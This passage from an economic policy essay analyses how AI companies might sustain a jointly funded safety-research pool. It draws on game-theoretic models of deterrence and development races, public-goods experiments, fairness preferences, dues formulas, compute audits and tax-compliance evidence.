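The sixty members could instead close the pool only when at least three of them appear to have defaulted in the same year. The chance of a mistaken closure would fall to 12% a year, and the pool would be worth about $822 million to each member. But a default that was noticed would then close the pool only if exactly two of the other 59 members also appeared to have defaulted, which has a 22% chance. Being noticed would therefore cost the defaulter about $160 million on average. That is more than the $95.5 million gained from a complete default, but defaulting would be unprofitable only if the others noticed it at least 62% of the time. Collective punishment can therefore work with sixty members if their records are good. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem describes what happens as groups keep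 growing, and it doesn't give a size at which cooperation breaks down.

Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast collective sanctions with those that punish only the offender. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers has more than 7,000 members and monitors each one's sales. It can impound the syrup of a producer that breaks its rules without requiring anyone else to stop selling. Sugaya and Wolitzky predict that targeted sanctions like this work better than collective ones in large groups, but they note that this prediction still needs testing.

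Some members will also default involuntarily because they have run short of money or chips. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) modelled groups whose members are sometimes unable to contribute, and found that extra members strengthen the incentive to contribute in small groups and weaken it in large ones. A few members may never intend to contribute. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation breaks down in large populations where strangers meet at random if some people always act the same way. Pool members are not strangers, so that result applies only loosely, but a single company that never contributes would close a pool with a strict grim trigger.

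### Would they really close the pool?

Even with perfect records, the threat to withdraw deters members only if they believe the others will carry it out. Suppose one of the sixty pays nothing and everybody sees it. If the other 59 keep contributing, each pays $100 million a year and receives 59 × $4.5 million, or $265.5 million, for a net gain of $165.5 million. If they close the pool, each gives up that $165.5 million a year in response to a loss of $4.5 million.

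| What one member did | Cost to each other member | What each gives up per year by closing the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One of six paid nothing | $45 million | $125 million |
| One of six withheld 5% | $2.25 million | $168 million |
| One of sixty paid nothing | $4.5 million | $165.5 million |
| One of sixty withheld 5% | $225,000 | $170 million |

A threat to withdraw support is least believable when the defection is small and the pool is large. A board might conceivably give up $125 million a year over a partner that had cost it $45 million, but it seems very unlikely to give up $170 million over one that had cost it $225,000.

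In theory the threat is still consistent. If each member expects all the others to stop paying, it should stop too, because a company paying alone in the sixty-member pool would lose $95.5 million a year. But companies can talk to each other, and after a default all of them would prefer to agree to overlook it. The defaulter knows this before it defaults. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if its members would not want to abandon the punishment when the time came, and the grim trigger is not renegotiation-proof here.

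If the other members overlook the default, the defaulter keeps $95.5 million a year and any other member can try the same. The pool may then shrink towards the 23 payers in the treaty models described earlier.

The threat of closure is more believable when a defection would end the project without anyone having to decide to end it, as with Hume's meadow or a testing centre that cannot open without all six payments. It is less believable for a grant fund, which can always make one fewer grant and stay open.

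### Two companies in a race

With only two companies, no larger group could carry on after a defection. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The companies choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), and they withhold restraint from each other instead of money. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The companies are racing if both develop at full speed, and pacing if both keep level with safety knowledge.

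A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard. The actual risk may rise, and the effective hazard is the constant level of risk that would make racing equally attractive. The last column uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5).

| Effective hazard | What can last | In the illustration |
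|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, not all-out racing | Above 1 |

When the risk is low, both companies earn more by racing. In the middle range, both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In the illustration, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival races regardless earns 0.3396 times its starting rate of profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 times if it races from the start. When the risk is high enough, a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

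The outcome also depends heavily on where the companies start. If safety is already too far behind, the leader races forever even under the strategy that supports pacing.

Under a grim trigger, both companies pace until one races, and then both race from then on. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so the threat is credible. The threat sustains permanent pacing whenever pacing is more profitable than racing.

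Hidden progress weakens this deterrent. Fudenberg and Koh considered companies whose new models become profitable, and visible to rivals, only after a delay. A company that breaks away in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. With a constant risk of 0.9 and their discount rate of 3, by their formulas, pacing is worth 0.40 times the starting rate of profit. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once and 0.417 if it never finds out, so a company will hold back unless it can hide its progress for long enough. These numbers are illustrative and don't show how many months of secrecy would be too many for real companies. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high risk it can survive any delay.

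Chips withheld from a pool raise the same difficulty, because the models trained on them may stay inside the company for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses companies that can stop developing only permanently, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If delays tend to be long, both may race until disaster strikes. If they tend to be short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has. When companies are also unsure whether a rival is the type that never stops, and trust is at a middling level, speeding up detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately, because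 each company loses less by waiting to see what the other does. Members of a pool that publishes payments as they arrive could be similarly tempted to hold back until the others have paid.

### Matching a shortfall

Members could respond in proportion instead. Suppose each pays the same percentage of its dues next year as the others paid on average this year. If one of six members pays only 95% every year, each of the other five sees an average of 99% and pays that the next year. Their payments then move a fifth of the remaining way toward 95% each year. If a dollar is worth 10% less with each year of delay, the defaulter saves $27.5 million over the life of the pool but loses $72 million because the others pay less.

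With sixty members, the response is much slower. If one company contributes 95% of what it owes, the average falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the other members close only 1/59 of the gap with that company each year. The defaulter saves about $48 million and loses less than $18 million, so it profits from withholding 5%.

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) propose a way to remove the delay. Each member writes its response into a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and cannot change it afterwards. The system moves money only after finding a payment level at which all the responses agree. A member that committed to paying 95% would immediately bring everyone to 95%, and would lose $8.5 million a year in a pool of either size. In the version they favour, each member matches the average of the others, rounded down. This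 protects members from paying more than the rest. If one member never pays, everyone's payment falls to zero.

Rounding down is dangerous if members apply it to last year's accounts. If payments move in steps of 5% and one of the sixty members accidentally pays 5% too little for one year, the other 59 will round the 99.9% average down and pay 95% the next year. A year later everybody will be paying 95%, and nobody will go back to 100%, because each is matching the rest. Twenty such accidents would empty the pool. Members could avoid this by ignoring shortfalls of up to 5%, but then they would effectively owe only 95%, and if all sixty paid only that, the pool would lose $300 million a year.

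Members could instead respond to a 5% shortfall by all paying 5% less for one year and then returning to full payment. Accidents would not accumulate, and a false alarm would cost each member only $8.5 million. In the sixty-member pool, this response would cost the defaulter 0.9 × $8.5 million, or $7.65 million, against a gain of about $4.8 million. To deter the shortfall, the others would therefore have to notice it at least 62% of the time, compared with only 0.31% under the threat of closing the pool. In the six-member pool, they would have to notice it 36% of the time. The response would still cost each member of the larger pool about 38 times what the shortfall did.

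## How do views of a fair share affect whether members keep paying?

Many people will pay their share only while others pay theirs, and they resent covering for someone who doesn't. They often respond to a 5% shortfall even when responding costs them far more than the shortfall does. A company that considered only its own money would overlook it. These reactions can lead to more defaults and to arguments about what each member owed.

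### Paying as long as others pay

A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes as long as enough others do. Conditional cooperators are hard to identify by watching what people give, because someone who gives a lot may simply be generous. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, addressed this by asking each person how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by the others.

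The 44 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, which returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. The students first named a single contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll decided whose table counted in each group. If the other three had given an average of 6 tokens, that student contributed the amount entered for 6, so any entry in the table could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

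Thirteen of the 44 students entered zero on all 21 lines, as a selfish player would. Half gave more when the others gave more. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

The conditional cooperators favoured themselves a little. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only about 12% of the group's entries were higher than what the others gave.

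Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 people and classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled schedules from more than 7,000 participants in 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount regardless of what others did. Estimates of how closely people match one another vary more. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classed 38.8% of participants as matching others exactly or almost exactly, a far larger share than the earlier four out of 44.

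Companies may not behave like individual students, and the evidence on groups is mixed. Charness and Sutter's review found that teams were usually more calculating than individuals. But in *Teams contribute more and punish less* (2016), teams of three contributed more to a public good than individuals did when nobody could punish anyone.

### Why contributions run down

Fischbacher and Gächter also had their 140 participants play ten rounds with new partners each time, and asked them in every round what they expected the others to give. On average, the participants' tables followed the rule

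$$\text{own contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{others' average}.$$

If everyone started at 8 tokens, roughly what people gave in the first round, and expected the others to repeat what they did last time, contributions would fall to 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and settle at about 1.7. Real contributions fell more slowly. People revised their expectations gradually, giving more weight to their previous guess than to what they had just seen. They also gave somewhat more than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds.

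To find the cause of the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game and changed one assumption at a time. When simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at 8 tokens, so pessimism alone could not explain the fall. When every player followed the average rule, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory, even though these groups had no free-riders. The simulated decline levelled off towards the end, whereas the real one continued. Free-riders speed up the decline, but it also happens without them when fairly decent people each give slightly less than they expect others to give.

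The same thing could happen slowly in a pool. Suppose each of six members owes $100 million a year. All of them pay in full the first year, and after that each pays 95% of what the others paid on average the year before. The pool collects $600 million in the first year, $570 million in the second and $359 million in the eleventh. A company could easily pay 5% less than its partners had without feeling that it was cheating, for example by valuing its chips generously or giving itself some credit for work in its own laboratory.

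### The effect of one visible default

Suppose five of the six members each pay the same percentage of their dues that their partners paid on average the year before, and the sixth never pays. The five pay in full the first year, but their partners' average is only 80%, so they pay 80% the next year, then 64%, then 51%. In the fifth year the pool collects $205 million instead of $600 million, and the defaulter's own dues account for only $100 million of the shortfall.

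Spreading the loss over more members makes each member's cut smaller but doesn't reduce the total. In a pool of sixty, each of the other 59 members would cut its payment by only 1.7% in the second year, but those cuts would still add up to $100 million, exactly as in the smaller pool.

If nobody had noticed the default, the others would have kept paying and the pool would have lost only the defaulter's $100 million a year. A company that publicly refuses to pay a disputed $5 million could therefore do more harm than one that quietly supplies chips worth $20 million less than it claims.

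Publishing members' records is therefore riskier than it looked when the only concern was catching defaulters. Publishing names as well as totals may reduce that risk. If members can see that one company caused a fall in the total, they have less reason to conclude that companies in general have stopped paying.

### When fairness outweighs the gain from leaving

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If *x* is the money each member ends up with, member *i*'s satisfaction is

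$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0).$$

α measures how much the member minds being behind the others, and β how much it minds being ahead. These are not the profit rates α and β of the two racing companies. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that nobody would throw away a dollar to reduce a lead by a dollar, so β is below 1.

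When the other five members of the six-member pool all pay, a member that defaults gains $55 million. It also ends up $100 million ahead of each of them, because it gets the same research and has kept its dues. The lead costs it β times $100 million in discomfort, so it will pay if β is at least 0.55. With sixty members the gain is $95.5 million but the lead is still $100 million, so β has to be at least 0.955. In general, a member stays in although it would make money by leaving if

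$$\beta \ge 1-m,$$

where *m* is the per-member return. The figure is the same for a 5% shortfall, since the gain and the lead both shrink to a twentieth.

A default in the larger pool takes far less from each partner, but a member that dislikes being ahead would feel no better about it, because it still ends up just as far ahead of them. Few people seem to dislike being ahead enough to keep paying. Fehr and Schmidt, working from bargaining experiments, assumed that 40% of people have a β (aversion to being ahead) of 0.6 and the rest 0.25 or less. On those figures, 40% would stay in the small pool and nobody in the large one. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.33 for aversion to being ahead and 0.47 for aversion to being behind. Someone with that average β would default in either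 pool.

Paying becomes harder to bear once somebody else has defaulted. If one of the six has paid nothing, another member that pays will be $100 million behind it. If that member defaults too, it gains $55 million and draws level with the first defaulter, but it is now ahead of the other four. Since the formula averages over five partners, being behind one of them costs 20α and being ahead of four costs 80β, in millions of dollars. The member will therefore keep paying only if

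$$80\beta \ge 55 + 20\alpha.$$

A member with an α of 1 would need a β of about 0.94 to keep paying. A member with a β of 0.6 would have paid while everyone else did, but would now stop.

Fehr and Schmidt proved that nobody contributes in equilibrium if committed free-riders make up a fraction greater than *m*/2 of the other members. Two free-riders are enough in both the six-member and the sixty-member pool, because *m* is much lower in the larger one. The theorem covers a single round, so it leaves out any fear of losing next year's research. But it fits how people behave in the last round of repeated experiments, where 73% of the 1,042 participants in the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected contributed nothing.

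In their formula, Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that equal outcomes are fair. They thought this natural in a laboratory, where people arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. AI developers differ greatly in size, so a small company might think it fair to pay less than Google.

### Dividing $600 million among unequal companies

Suppose six companies have 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4% of the group's computing power. They could pay $100 million each, or split the $600 million in proportion to their computing power. In the table, each dollar still produces $2.70 of benefits, but the companies receive those benefits in proportion to their computing power, assuming that a bigger company has more business to lose.

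| Share of computing power | Proportional dues | Benefit | Net with equal dues | Net with proportional dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $240m | $648m | $548m | $408m |
| 25% | $150m | $405m | $305m | $255m |
| 15% | $90m | $243m | $143m | $153m |
| 10% | $60m | $162m | $62m | $102m |
| 6% | $36m | $97m | –$3m | $61m |
| 4% | $24m | $65m | –$35m | $41m |

With equal dues, the two smallest companies would lose money by joining. Proportional dues leave all six companies better off and cut what the smallest would gain by defaulting from $89 million to $21 million. But they also make the pool depend on its largest member, which supplies 40% of the money instead of a sixth.

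If all six companies instead benefit equally, each gets $270 million from a full pool. The largest then nets only $30 million after paying $240 million, while the smallest nets $246 million. The largest could gain $132 million by defaulting. So whether proportional dues hold the pool together or strain it depends on how much each company benefits from safety research, which nobody can measure precisely.

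In the table's example, the 40% company would pay even if nobody else did, like the dominant member in the earlier example. Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser developed this idea into a theory of military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), with NATO as their main example. The largest ally values the common defence most and buys a great deal of it for its own benefit. The smaller allies then have more protection than they would have bought for themselves, and little reason to add to it.

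Members' shares could be based on revenue instead of computing power. Revenue is easier to check, since listed companies publish audited accounts, but the members would argue over which revenue to count. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so they would want to count only AI sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and would prefer to count all revenue. A new laboratory with many chips and few customers would be happy with either definition.

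A company that earns a lot from each chip would rather have dues based on computing power. Members would probably then disagree about rented chips, because a cloud company would want them counted as its tenants' and the tenants would want them counted as the cloud company's. But dividing the burden by computing power has an advantage when members contribute chips. If every company gives up 1% of its computing power, none gains ground on the others. Equal dues, by contrast, would weigh more on smaller companies. If the six companies had computing power worth a combined $60 billion (an invented figure), equal dues of $100 million would take 4.2% of the smallest company's computing power and only 0.4% of the largest's.

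Members could also pay according to how dangerous their models are, much as an insurer might charge them under joint liability. This is the only one of these rules that would let a company cut its bill by becoming safer. Companies that believe they are more careful than their rivals would favour it, and most companies probably believe this. A company that lets anyone download its models would expect a high danger rating and would probably object. Members would also have to trust whoever did the rating.

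### When each company has its own idea of fairness

People disagree about such rules even when they have nothing at stake. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, asked 225 students, acting as neutral arbitrators for groups of three, what two members should fairly give when the third gave less than the maximum. The table shows which rule their answers fitted.

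| Rule | All three alike | One has twice as much money | One benefits 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 74% | 12% | 16% |
| In proportion to money or benefit | – | 36% | 24% |
| Equal final earnings | – | 26% | 29% |
| Everyone gives the maximum | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Something else | 13% | 24% | 31% |

When the members were alike, most of the rules gave the same result and most students agreed, but no rule had majority support when the members differed.

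Reuben and Riedl then had 210 people play the game for ten rounds. When members could not punish each other, every type of group drifted towards free-riding, so having an idea of what was fair did not make people act on it. When members could fine one another, those with twice as much money generally gave twice as much. Where one member benefited more, members contributed about equally and tended to enforce whichever rule suited them. That suggests AI companies will find it easier to agree on who can afford to pay than on who gains the most. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) likewise cite half a dozen experiments in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when their members valued the public good differently.

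Governments have often settled on proportional rules. Reuben and Riedl mention European fishing cuts in proportion to fleet size, and a eurozone rescue fund to which each country contributed in proportion to its capital in the European Central Bank. Both rules used existing figures, which leaves less to argue about.

Self-interest makes it even harder to agree on a fair share. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment that asked people what someone should be paid for ten hours of work if another person had been paid $25 for seven. People who imagined working the ten hours said $35.24 on average, almost exactly in proportion to the hours worked. Those who imagined working the seven hours said the other person should get $30.29. Both groups could have defended their answers in good faith, and a large and a small developer could likewise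 disagree in good faith about their dues.

In experiments described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), pairs of people played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same file and guessed what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants', and pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to fail to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein think the bias in these guesses arose because people evaluated the information selectively, and they report that it also affected real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

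A pool could fall well short of its budget because members disagree about what is fair, even if none of them means to cheat. Suppose each of the six companies sincerely favours whichever rule costs it less, and pays accordingly. The two largest pay $100 million each, and the others pay $90 million, $60 million, $36 million and $24 million. The pool collects $410 million and is $190 million short, although every member believes it has paid its fair share. Each member can see others paying less than it thinks they owe, which gives a conditional cooperator a reason to cut its own payment next year.

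Telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. But when Babcock and colleagues had each side list the weaknesses in its own case before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The participants were 98 business students, and companies have lawyers, rivals and precedents to worry about. Still, it would take little effort for each developer to write down the best arguments against its preferred rule. Developers could also agree on the formula before anyone collects the figures, when it is harder to tell who will gain from each definition.

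### Whether the leaders should pay more

Two reasons to charge the leading developers more are that they can afford it and that they create more of the risk. Blomquist and colleagues warn against blurring the leaders' responsibility for that risk, and add that safety requirements should not entrench existing inequalities between countries. This second point counts against charging a laboratory in a poor country the same flat fee as Google.

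Smaller companies would like the argument that dues should depend on who has created the risk so far. The leaders' best reply is that this rewards late entrants. A late entrant can copy published methods, use safety research that others paid for, and build a model about as dangerous as the leaders' models were a year earlier. Its safety staff may be smaller and less experienced, yet it would pay very little.

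The strength of this reply depends on how many years of computing power the rule counts. Suppose a company has 4% of the computing power for two years and 25% in the third. It would pay 11% of the $600 million, or $66 million, if dues follow a three-year average, and $150 million if they follow its current share. Charging members on current computing power would remove most of the late entrant's advantage. It would also suit the purpose of the pool, since the research is meant to make future models safer rather than to compensate anyone for past ones.

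Even so, a company that joined in the sixth year could use $3 billion worth of earlier research without having paid for any of it.

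## Can audits and penalties make small defections unprofitable?

A fine punishes only the defector, so the other members don't have to close the pool and give up $170 million a year over a shortfall that cost each of them $225,000. But someone has to find the shortfall first, and the fine has to be large enough to make up for the shortfalls that go undetected.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Suppose the pool detects a defection with probability *q* and then charges a fine *F*. If the defector gains *G*, defecting doesn't pay when

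$$qF > G.$$

If the pool detects a complete default one time in five, the fine must exceed five times the defector's gain to deter it. In the six-member pool the defector gains $55 million, so the fine must exceed $275 million. With sixty members it gains $95.5 million, and the fine must exceed $477.5 million. A member of the larger pool that withholds 5% of its contribution gains only about $4.8 million, but the pool might detect so small a shortfall only one time in fifty. The fine would then have to be about $239 million, nearly 48 times the $5 million withheld.

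Those figures assume that members pay their dues in cash. In the six-member pool, a company that withheld chips and used them to get ahead gained an extra $38 million, which would raise the fine for a complete default from $275 million to $465 million.

A pool would presumably also require a member caught defecting to pay what it owed. The member then keeps its gain only if it escapes detection, and the condition for deterrence becomes *qF* > (1 − *q*)*G*. This cuts the fine needed to deter a complete default in the larger pool from $477.5 million to $382 million, but the fine for the hidden shortfall falls only from $239 million to $234 million.

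In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of detection is exactly as good as doubling the fine. That stops being true once the pool makes mistakes. If it wrongly fines an honest member with probability *f*, honesty costs *fF* on average and defecting costs *qF*, so only the difference deters:

$$(q-f)F > G.$$

The table applies this to a 5% shortfall in the sixty-member pool, assuming that the pool wrongly fines 1% of honest members each year.

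| Chance of catching the shortfall | Fine needed | Average cost of wrongful fines to each honest member |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $477.5 million | $4.8 million a year |
| 10% | $53 million | $530,000 a year |
| 50% | $9.7 million | $97,000 a year |
| 90% | $5.4 million | $54,000 a year |

With the least accurate records, an honest company would lose as much to mistaken fines as a cheating company gains by cheating, so no sensible company would join. Better measurement is more effective than raising fines because it reduces both the fine needed to deter cheating and the cost of mistaken fines.

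Very large fines are also hard to collect. A company facing a $239 million fine over a disputed $5 million would fight the finding for years or leave the pool. It would lose little by leaving, because an outsider still gets $265.5 million worth of research a year from the other 59 members. The pool could hold a deposit to cover the fine, though the law may not let competitors fine one another.

The pool can audit a random sample of members each year instead of all of them. Suppose a thorough audit reliably finds a 5% shortfall and costs $1 million (an invented price). Auditing all sixty members would cost $60 million, or 1% of their dues. Auditing twelve would cost $12 million and give each member a one-in-five chance of being audited. A fine of about $24 million would then be enough to make the shortfall unprofitable. That is still nearly five times the sum withheld, but companies might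 agree to it.

### Metering a contribution of compute

Deterrence therefore depends on how well the pool can measure what it receives. Cash is easy to measure, but computing power is harder. The pool can measure it most reliably by running its own cluster, a group of linked machines, on hardware its members have supplied or paid for. The cluster's scheduling software records who ran each job, on which chips and for how long, so the pool doesn't have to rely on the donor's records.

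Members could instead keep their machines, let outside researchers use them or do safety work in-house, and report the total compute used. An auditor would then have to check each company's own account of how its machines were used.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for audits of that kind. To verify that companies have slowed down, auditors would check how much computing power goes into making models more capable. Each company would log every job in GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), along with the chip type, user, model and data. It would then weight the chips by type, sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the shares. Capability research takes 66% of the computing power in one of the paper's sample disclosures and 20% in another, from a company that has slowed down.

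Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat. They describe attacks on the logging and on the later weighting and sorting, and argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. An audit with that error could easily distinguish 66% from 20%, but it would not reveal a 5% shortfall in a contribution that might be only 1% of a company's computing power.

A pool-run cluster avoids much of this trouble, but the pool still has to decide what counts as an hour. Suppose a member owes a million hours and delivers them on old chips that do a third as much work per hour as current ones. A simple meter would record full delivery, but if the pool weighted hours by performance, it would record only a third of a million. Members could dispute the weights, since a chip that runs small models well may lack the memory for large ones. The pool could settle such disputes by running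 a standard job on every member's machines, without warning, and crediting each member according to how fast the job finishes.

The pool also needs a rule about when members deliver. If rental prices fall by 25% each year, a member that delivers this year's hours next year saves 25% of the cost, even if it delivers them all. Quarterly targets would expose the delay. To deal with donors that offer only hours in the middle of the night, the pool could count an hour only if a researcher was able to reserve it in advance and use it without interruption.

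Valuing a contribution in dollars allows a much larger distortion than a 5% shortfall. If a member values its compute hours at a list price twice what its large customers pay, it delivers only half of what it owes while the accounts show full delivery. The pool could instead value each hour at what those customers paid in the previous quarter, which an auditor can check against invoices.

No meter can detect relabelling, because whether work was relabelled depends on what the company would have done without the pool. When outsiders choose the projects that run on a shared cluster, a member has little chance to pass off work it had already planned as a contribution. If members instead report in-house work as their contribution, an auditor would have to compare it with plans from before the pledge, and companies rarely write those plans with an auditor in mind.

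Neither arrangement stops a member from cutting its own safety research to cover its dues. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how much computing the company devoted to safety in total before and after it joined. The auditor would also have to decide whether that total should grow as the company adds chips. If a company doubled its chips but kept safety research at the same number of computing hours, the share of its computing spent on safety would halve.

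### What tax collectors have learned

Tax authorities have dealt for decades with people who know more about their own finances than any inspector does. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by how much of it third parties report or withhold tax from.

| What the tax authority receives | Share of income misreported | Nearest equivalent in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from a third party, and tax withheld in advance | 1% | A cluster that the pool runs |
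| Reports from a third party only | 6% | Invoices from an independent cloud company |
| Little or nothing except the taxpayer's own return | 55% | A member's own report of internal use |

The last column is an analogy, and AI companies might be more or less honest than sole traders. But the differences are so large that even a rough resemblance would matter. They also give good reason to doubt that catching people afterwards can replace seeing the money in the first place. The IRS projects that Americans did not voluntarily pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, and $539 billion of that was underreporting on returns filed on time. Voluntary payments covered 85.0% of what was due. Enforcement and late payments raised the figure only to 86.9%, according to an IRS email archived by Political Emails. That comparison leaves out people who paid honestly because they feared an audit. The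 projections rest largely on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, so they are less recent than they look.

American wage earners may differ from sole traders in more than how visible their income is, since someone who wants to hide income has a reason to work for himself. A Danish experiment helps with this problem because the researchers chose at random whom to audit. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority on the returns of more than 40,000 people. Auditors thoroughly examined about half of them and left the rest unaudited. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters warning that they would certainly be audited, sent others letters warning that half the people in their group would be audited, and sent the rest no letter.

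The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported, but a good deal on income that people reported themselves. People who had been audited or received a warning letter declared more self-reported income. Neither measure affected the other income, where there was little to correct. Letters warning of a certain audit had a stronger effect than letters warning of a 50% chance. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay their taxes because they can't cheat, and that they would be less honest if they could.

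Third-party reporting would help a pool only if the third party were independent of the contributor. An employer that reports wages usually has no stake in its employee's tax bill. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon own large cloud businesses, so an invoice for the computing power that Google DeepMind contributed might come from Google. Even an independent cloud company may not want to embarrass one of its largest customers. A start-up that rents all its chips would be much easier to check than a large company that owns its data centres, although the large company's shortfall would usually be bigger.

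### Punishment by other members

Once members can see who has contributed too little, they might punish that member themselves. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let people do this in a game with the same group size and payoffs as the 2001 experiment on conditional cooperators. After seeing what the others had given, a member could pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in the group.

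In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, members contributed an average of about 38% of their tokens without punishment and about 85% with it. By the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, roughly 80% of people who could be punished contributed all their tokens. Fines cost both the punisher and the punished money, so groups with punishment earned less than groups without it in the early rounds, but more in later rounds, when there was less to punish.

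People may not want penalties at first. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, had 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group where members could fine or reward one another and a group where they could not. Only about a third initially chose the group with fines and rewards. By the end, more than 90% were in it and contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing. A developer that refuses to join a pool with penalties might change its mind after watching one work, though developers can't switch pools as quickly or as often as the participants could switch groups.

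Other results are much less favourable. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment in 16 cities. In some cities, participants fined generous contributors as well as free-riders, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. When participants could fine each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Fining generous contributors was more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

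Something similar could happen among competitors. A company that has paid a fine could demand an audit of whichever member reported it, or dispute that member's chip prices every quarter. If members vote on penalties, two large developers could vote together to penalize a smaller one that had paid in full. This would be harder if those who can file complaints could not also decide them.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, participants knew exactly how much everyone else had contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, gave participants unreliable information about one another. Participants still punished readily, but when the information was poor enough, punishment failed to produce high contributions and left people worse off than if nobody could punish. Members of a compute pool who had to guess at one another's chip-hours would be in a similar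 position, and letting them impose stronger penalties could make things worse.

### Who pays for enforcement

Investigating a partner costs money, and everybody benefits if it works. Toshio Yamagishi (1986) pointed out in *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* that people can therefore free-ride on enforcement just as they free-ride on the thing it protects. In his experiment, people could pay into a fund used to fine whoever in their group had contributed least. Many did, and those who trusted others less paid more.

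Whether any member would investigate alone depends on the size of the pool. Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and is certain to recover a missing $5 million.

| | 6 members | 60 members |
|---|---|---|
| Each other member gets back | $2.25 million | $225,000 |
| A member investigating alone nets | $1.25 million | –$775,000 |
| All the other members together net | $10.25 million | $12.3 million |

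In the small pool, any member would profit from pursuing the defector alone, though each would rather someone else did it. In the large pool, nobody would profit alone, even though the members as a group would gain more than twelve times the cost. If the 59 split the bill, each would pay about $17,000 to get back $225,000, but they have no prior agreement to split it.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared peer and pool punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, using a model of a population whose members copy whichever strategies earn more. Peer punishers pay to fine a free-rider after finding one. Pool punishers pay into a police fund before anyone decides whether to contribute. They spend this money even when there is nobody to punish, so peer punishment does better on cost alone. It prevailed in the model as long as people who contributed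 but didn't help to punish went unpunished themselves.

Once people who left punishment to others were punished too, the police fund prevailed over peer punishment, because a missing payment to the fund is visible at once. A member that would never punish anyone looks just like the rest until somebody defects, so peer enforcement can decay unnoticed during a long run of good behaviour. A population with a police fund is less likely to be unprepared when defection starts.

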